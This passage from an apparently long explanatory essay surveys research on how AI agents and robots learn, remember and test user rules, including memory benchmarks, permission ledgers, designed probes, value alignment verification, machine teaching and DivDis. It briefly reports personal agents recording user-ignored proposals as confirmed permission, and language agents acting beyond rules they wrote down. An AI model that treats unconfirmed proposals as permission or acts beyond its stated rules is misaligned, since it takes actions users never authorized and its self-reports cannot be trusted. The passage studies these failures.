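TellOnce's explicit scope might also help with the memory trap, because it addresses the loss of conditions that makes notes too broad. On 192 test instructions, its procedure stored none of the 48 that applied only to the current task and deferred all 24 that left unclear when the rule should take effect. It got the whole decision right, including scope and conditions, in 175 cases.

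But Zhou and colleagues worded those instructions to vary duration and scope in a controlled way. A user who says "you don't need to keep asking me" specifies neither. If TellOnce followed its design, it would store nothing, and the user would have to repeat the complaint.

If it did store the complaint as a general rule, its checks could make the agent more dangerous. A check for "never ask for confirmation" might flag the agent's question about the $1.2 million payment and send the reply back for revision. The main experiments probably wouldn't reveal this problem, because they count preferences the agent fails to follow, not rules it applies too widely.

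Selecting the right rules also becomes harder as they accumulate. When the library grew from 47 rules to 497, TellOnce forgot more often, with the share of applicable rules it found falling from 93.3% to 80.0%. It overgeneralized more often too, with the share of its selected rules that applied falling from 84.8% to 70.2%.

The tests in *The Memory Trap* miss the opposite error. An agent that asked for confirmation before every action would score perfectly on the tasks where it should consult the user, even though it would be ignoring the original correction. *PairPref* (2026) avoids this by testing the same remembered preference in one context where it applies and another where it doesn't. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks in which an agent has to recognize that a preference is out of scope. For example, an agent shouldn't omit required details from a team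 report because the user likes concise writing.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses paired tests for permissions. In one example, an assistant proposes to decline unwanted sales pitches without consulting the user. In the tests of scope, the user accepts such an arrangement only in certain situations. The agent later faces one case inside that scope and one outside it, and gets credit only if it acts in the first and asks in the second.

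No combination of four language models and six memory conditions got more than 43% of these pairs right. The best result came from a model that had the entire conversation available. Across the whole benchmark, the evidence that agents with the full conversation needed was accessible in 71% of their errors, so better storage alone wouldn't have prevented those errors.

Chen and colleagues also found a more extreme write-time error in two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, which sometimes stored proposals that the user had ignored. They recorded 86% to 100% of these stored proposals as confirmed information or facts about the user. An agent that later reads such a record will find what looks like permission, although the user never gave it.

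Their remedy is a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. The system checks each consequential action against the ledger before taking it. They compared this system with a version that had the same authorization rules and access to the original conversation but no ledger. With one memory system, a DeepSeek model got 57% of scope pairs right with the ledger and 37% without it. For a Qwen model, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

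## Choosing tests and questions that separate the rules

Chen and colleagues test a permission with two cases, one inside its scope and one outside. Two cases are also enough for the kitchen robot. After three identical stops, it may have adopted a rule that depends on the place (L), on people (P), on people and a sharp object (S), or on all three together (E), and two test cases can show which.

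### Two probes for four rules

Probe C changes the place by having the robot carry a knife past a person in the middle of the room. Probe D changes the load by having it carry a mug past a person at the counter end. A robot that follows P avoids passing the person in both probes, one that follows L only in D, one that follows S only in C, and one that follows E in neither.

To compare these with other probes, an observer can calculate how much information each should give. If *q* is the probability that the robot avoids the pass, given what the observer believes about its rule, the probe is worth

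*−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)*

bits. That comes to 1 when both outcomes are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. Singling out one of four equally likely rules takes 2 bits.

| Situation | Rules that avoid it | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Knife past a person at the counter end (the original stop) | L, P, S, E | 0 bits |
| Knife past a person elsewhere (C) | P, S | 1 bit |
| Mug past a person at the counter end (D) | L, P | 1 bit |
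| Mug past a person elsewhere | P | 0.81 bits |
| Knife at the counter end, nobody near | L | 0.81 bits |
| Mug at the counter end, nobody near | L | 0.81 bits |
| Knife elsewhere, nobody near | None | 0 bits |
| Mug elsewhere, nobody near | None | 0 bits |

No other pair of situations separates all four rules. Repeating the original stop doesn't help separate them, although it's probably the first thing an owner would try.

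Robots also make mistakes, so one run of each probe may mislead. Suppose the robot acts against its own rule one time in ten. If it avoids C and goes through with D, S has a probability of 0.81. Repeating each probe once and getting the same results raises that probability to 0.98.

A fifth possible rule, K, is never to carry a knife. It also fits the three stops, and it gives the same answers to C and D as S does. Two yes/no probes have only four possible outcomes, so no two probes could separate all five rules. The observer needs a third probe, a knife carried elsewhere with nobody near, which would not have helped separate the original four rules. Only a robot that avoids C and accepts D needs this third probe, so the test averages 2.4 probes if the five rules are equally likely.

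If the observer considers all 128 sets of forbidden situations that include the original one, the test needs seven probes, one for every other situation. With ten yes/no features instead of three, it would need 1,023. A short test is possible only because the observer has excluded most of the possible rules in advance.

### An exam for a learned reward

A robot with a learned reward may not follow any of these rules exactly. It weighs a pass against a detour, and the weights can take any value. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) study how a person can check such a robot with as few questions as possible.

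Suppose the robot's reward falls by *a* each time it carries a knife past someone and by *b* for each extra meter it travels. The owner would accept up to 6 extra meters to avoid one pass. Her kitchen has three places where the robot must choose, with detours of 2, 4 and 9 meters, so she wants it to take the first two and skip the third. The robot will do so if

*a > 2b*, *a > 4b* and *a < 9b*.

The second and third conditions together imply that *b* is positive, and the first then follows from the second. The owner can therefore drop the question about the 2-meter detour. A robot that answers the other two correctly will make the right choice in all three places, even if its weights differ from hers.

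With more features there are more inequalities, but the tester still needs only the questions whose answers don't follow from the others. If the robot passes, whatever is best by its reward is also best by the owner's. This is guaranteed only if the robot acts optimally for its reward, that reward is a weighted sum of features the tester knows, and the robot's answers come from the same reward as its actions. The CoinRun agent would fail the last condition, because the part that estimated future reward had generalized differently from the part that chose its moves. Brown and colleagues also proposed approximate tests, including some for people who can't write down their reward, and tried them in grid worlds and simulated driving.

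A robot with *a* = 4.5*b* passes the owner's test, but in another kitchen with a 5-meter detour, it will carry the knife past the person. An owner who can design the test kitchens could instead test detours of 5.9 and 6.1 meters. A robot that passed would then disagree with her only about detours between those lengths. Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many environments.

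*[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, an independent replication, rebuilt the method from scratch and found high accuracy with few questions. The method also got good results with more possible actions and with rewards that weren't weighted sums of the features. These checks used grid worlds, so they don't show how the test would work with a robot that has learned its own features from camera images.

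### Lessons that leave less to test

An owner who knows which rule she wants can also choose better examples in the first place. Researchers call this machine teaching. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compare four kinds of feedback that such a teacher could give: demonstrations, choices between two paths, corrected paths and emergency stops. They assume that the teacher makes no mistakes, so each piece of feedback establishes that one path is at least as good as another:

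*w · [Φ(better path) − Φ(worse path)] ≥ 0*,

where *w* holds the reward weights and *Φ* adds up the features along a path. Each inequality removes some of the possible weights, and the volume of what remains measures the ambiguity.

In a small grid with two features, demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every budget from 1 to 20 pieces of feedback. Each demonstration supplies many inequalities because it compares the teacher's action with every alternative at each step. After 15 to 20 pieces, comparisons left almost as little ambiguity as demonstrations. The ambiguity left by corrections and stops leveled off early, and stops left the most. A stop only compares halting with continuing along the same path, so it gives no information about features that the path doesn't contain.

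Larian and colleagues prove that the order changes with unlimited feedback. Comparisons then leave less ambiguity than any of the other three types of feedback, provided the other feedback doesn't already imply every ranking. A comparison can rank two bad paths, or two paths with different starting points, which a demonstration never does. But demonstrations were still ahead at the largest amount of feedback they tested, so the theorem is a poor reason to replace demonstrations with comparisons when the owner has only ten minutes to give feedback.

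More feedback may not help if it all comes from one place. Suppose somebody always stands at the counter end and nobody stands anywhere else. Every path then passes a person exactly as often as it passes the counter end. A robot therefore ranks all paths the same way whether its weights for the place and for people are −3 and 0, 0 and −3, or −1 and −2. No feedback the owner gives in that kitchen can separate L from P until the person moves.

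Larian and colleagues prove in general that if a second environment lets the features vary in a combination that the first one holds fixed, even unlimited feedback in the first leaves some ambiguity about the reward. Their theorem covers stops, corrections and comparisons, as well as the experts' policies in the second-kitchen results described earlier. Across 200 random layouts of six squares each, the range of rewards consistent with complete optimal demonstrations varied from narrow to wide.

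Their teaching method, HSCOT, therefore chooses the environments first. It lists every inequality that feedback in any available environment could produce, then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new ones until it has covered the list. It chooses the feedback within those environments in the same way. The researchers generated 50 grids of each of two types and held out ten for testing. In the plain grids, rewards taught by HSCOT led to optimal behavior on the held-out layouts with all four kinds of feedback, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did not. In the grids with lava, HSCOT led to behavior that was close to optimal. Teaching by stops in the lava grids took 12 environments on average, while teaching by demonstrations took 5.5.

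Stops had one advantage over comparisons in the lava grids. When the feedback was random, the learner learned more from stops, because they clustered just before the lava, while two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched it. Feedback about danger is most useful near the danger, as long as it comes from more than one place.

A kitchen owner can follow the same logic without listing every inequality. If she wants S, stopping the robot in C rules out L and E, and letting it pass in D rules out L and P. So she needs one of each, and a fourth stop at the counter wouldn't help.

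### Questions from the robot

The owner may not know which rules the robot is considering, so it can be more efficient for the robot to ask questions. *Asking the Right Questions*, by Tabrez, Kawell and Hayes, describes PARSEC, a method that asks an open question about what went wrong and then yes/no questions. The robot arranges its possible constraints in a tree. General items such as "cup" or "distance" are near the top, combinations of them are lower down, and complete constraints, such as keeping the cup a certain distance from John, are at the ends of the branches. If the owner answers the open question with "The cup was too close", the robot starts with the combination of cup and distance and skips the branches about other objects.

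Tabrez and colleagues had 18 people watch videos of a robot arm doing three tasks wrongly and then correctly, and write one sentence about each on how to fix it. They ran their method 100 times on each sentence, shuffling the order of equally promising questions. It needed fewer questions on average than using the tree or the sentence alone, though it needed more when the sentence was vague. When each person's sentence counted only once, the differences in the pouring task weren't significant. The people had seen the correct behavior before they described it, but an owner at home would not have seen it.

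PARSEC can find only constraints that a designer has put in the tree. The constraints also apply to particular objects and people, so a robot that has learned to keep the cup away from John still has to learn whether to keep it away from his sister.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, have the robot look for gaps in its demonstrations before it asks anything. Suppose someone guides an arm carrying coffee across a table five times, and the cup stays upright each time but passes the laptop at distances of 12, 45, 30, 60 and 18 cm. Perhaps the person doesn't care about the laptop. Or perhaps she does, but was concentrating on not spilling. Their version of the noisily rational model gives each feature its own β:

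*p(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path))*,

where *φᵢ* is a feature, *θᵢ* is how much it matters to the person and *βᵢ* is how consistently she attended to it. The data depend only on the product of *βᵢ* and *θᵢ*. If either is zero, the path tells the robot nothing about the other, so it can't distinguish indifference from inattention.

The robot proceeds as follows:

1. It uses a language model to leave out features that few people would care about, such as the distance to an apple.
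2. It measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations.
3. It compares this with the variation in simulated demonstrations, some by people who attend to the feature and some by people who ignore it. From this it calculates which set of features the real person most probably neglected.
4. It says, for example, "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations that focus on this.
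5. It learns a reward from all the demonstrations, relying on the new ones mainly for the laptop and on the old ones for everything else.

In simulation, the robot began with ten demonstrations that neglected one of four features, then received up to five more. Asking about the feature it had identified worked better than asking about random ones, whichever feature was neglected. But when the neglected feature was the cup's height, the robot did well from the start, because paths that were good on the other three features also tended to be low.

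Twelve people then taught a real robot arm, giving three demonstrations for each of two neglected features under each of three conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward's performance rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for demonstrations, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed its current path. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether it could identify the neglected feature from real people's demonstrations.

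Most of the benefit came from the fifth step. Without the separate weighting, performance fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. The question probably helped more by telling the robot what each demonstration was about than by improving the demonstrations. People didn't find the task significantly easier, and as many preferred seeing the robot's path as hearing its question.

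The wording also caused a problem. Some participants took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and brought the cup closer than they otherwise would have. Others moved it as far away as possible. Merker and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the intended behavior. A question like D would also help, because it asks about a situation and the owner can answer yes or no.

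### When low variation misleads

This method treats low variation as a sign of care, but a feature can also stay the same because it had no chance to vary. Suppose the only clear route across the kitchen runs 1.5 meters from the table. The knife then passes the people at the table at that distance in every demonstration, whether or not the owner has thought about them. The robot concludes that she was attending to the distance and doesn't ask about it. The three stops are an extreme case, with no variation at all.

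The comparison in the third step can prevent this error, but only if the simulated demonstrations take place in the same kitchen. Both kinds of simulated person would then keep to the same route, so low variation would favor neither explanation. A simulation with open floor everywhere would make the owner look careful. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features may be constant or rare in training and that real features are often correlated, although their calculation treats the variations as independent. For example, if the owner always keeps the cup low to avoid spills, and low paths happen to stay away from the laptop, the cup's distance from the laptop will vary little even if she has never noticed the laptop.

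To avoid misreading the demonstrations, a robot could first check whether each feature had room to vary. If a feature didn't, more demonstrations in the same situation won't help, and the robot needs a new situation, such as C.

### Models trained to disagree

All these methods start from a list of rules or features. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) instead tries to have the learner produce the competing rules itself. In one example, a network learns to recognize cows and camels from photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. "Classify by animal" and "classify by background" fit these photographs equally well. Training several ordinary networks doesn't reveal the ambiguity, because they tend to favor the same easy cue. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in one simple setting, standard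 training favors a shortcut.

Their method, DivDis, trains one network with two outputs, called heads. Both heads must label the training photographs correctly. On a second, unlabeled set, which includes cows on sand and camels on grass, DivDis pushes the heads' answers toward statistical independence by minimizing the information they share. If this set contains all four combinations of animal and background equally often, an animal head and a background head share 0 bits, while two identical heads or two opposite ones share 1 bit. Requiring opposite answers wouldn't work, because a head that always contradicts a background classifier is still using the background. After training, a person labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the head that gets more of them right.

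The researchers tested this on photographs of birds in which waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land during training. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. With 4 labels, it outperformed two other methods that used 128. It did less well on portraits in which the misleading cue was common but not always present. There it scored 55.0% on the hardest group, compared with 81.1% for another method whose settings the researchers had tuned using labels for those groups. Without those labels, the other method scored 40.6%.

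In the kitchen, DivDis could train on the three stops and some permitted trips, with unlabeled recordings of other trips as the second set. If the heads made different predictions about a mug at the counter end, the robot would have found probe D without anyone listing the rules. But the recordings must include such a trip, and two heads can represent only two of the candidate rules. Lee and colleagues show that more heads can cover more candidates, at least for simple linear rules in two dimensions.

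*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) later used the idea differently, training heads to agree on clear satellite images and disagree on blurred ones so that disagreement signals an unfamiliar image. This needs no recordings from the new setting, but disagreement about blur doesn't show which rule is right. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) instead looks for a learner whose inductive bias avoids shortcuts without extra supervision. The owner wouldn't have to answer questions, but a better bias wouldn't be enough for a robot to learn an owner's unusual wishes.

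Unlabeled examples from the new setting don't guarantee success by themselves. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compared methods that adapt to such examples when the examples were scarce and misleading cues were strong. Most established methods generalized poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training.

### What each method asks of a person

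| Method | What people have to do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probes C and D | Stage two situations, several times if the robot is clumsy | Any rule that isn't on the list |
| Value alignment verification | Know which choices are right and ask a few questions | Unlisted features, and robots whose answers don't match their actions |
| HSCOT, from Larian and colleagues | Know the reward and give feedback in several environments | Differences that none of those environments reveals |
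| PARSEC, from Tabrez and colleagues | Describe the fault in a sentence, then answer yes or no | Constraints outside the tree |
| Naming a neglected feature, from Merker and colleagues | Give a first set of demonstrations and a few more on request | Features that had no room to vary |
| DivDis, from Lee and colleagues | Collect unlabeled examples and label a few | Cues that never separate in those examples |

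The methods that require the least effort from the owner rely on the most work by someone else, such as the designer who built PARSEC's tree. For one kitchen and a handful of rules, C and D are among the best options because they need no extra data and test what the robot actually does.

Probe C requires a person to stand in the way of a robot holding a knife, which is dangerous. A foam knife would be safer, but the result would be ambiguous, because the robot might avoid the knife for its shape or ignore it because it isn't sharp. Replacing the person with a mannequin creates the same ambiguity. Asking the robot what it would do is safer still, but its answer may not match its behavior, since some of the language agents in *The Memory Trap* went beyond the rules they had written down themselves. A sensible order is to run probe D first, then probe C with the substitutes, and finally probe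 C with the real knife, slowly and with a hand on the stop button.
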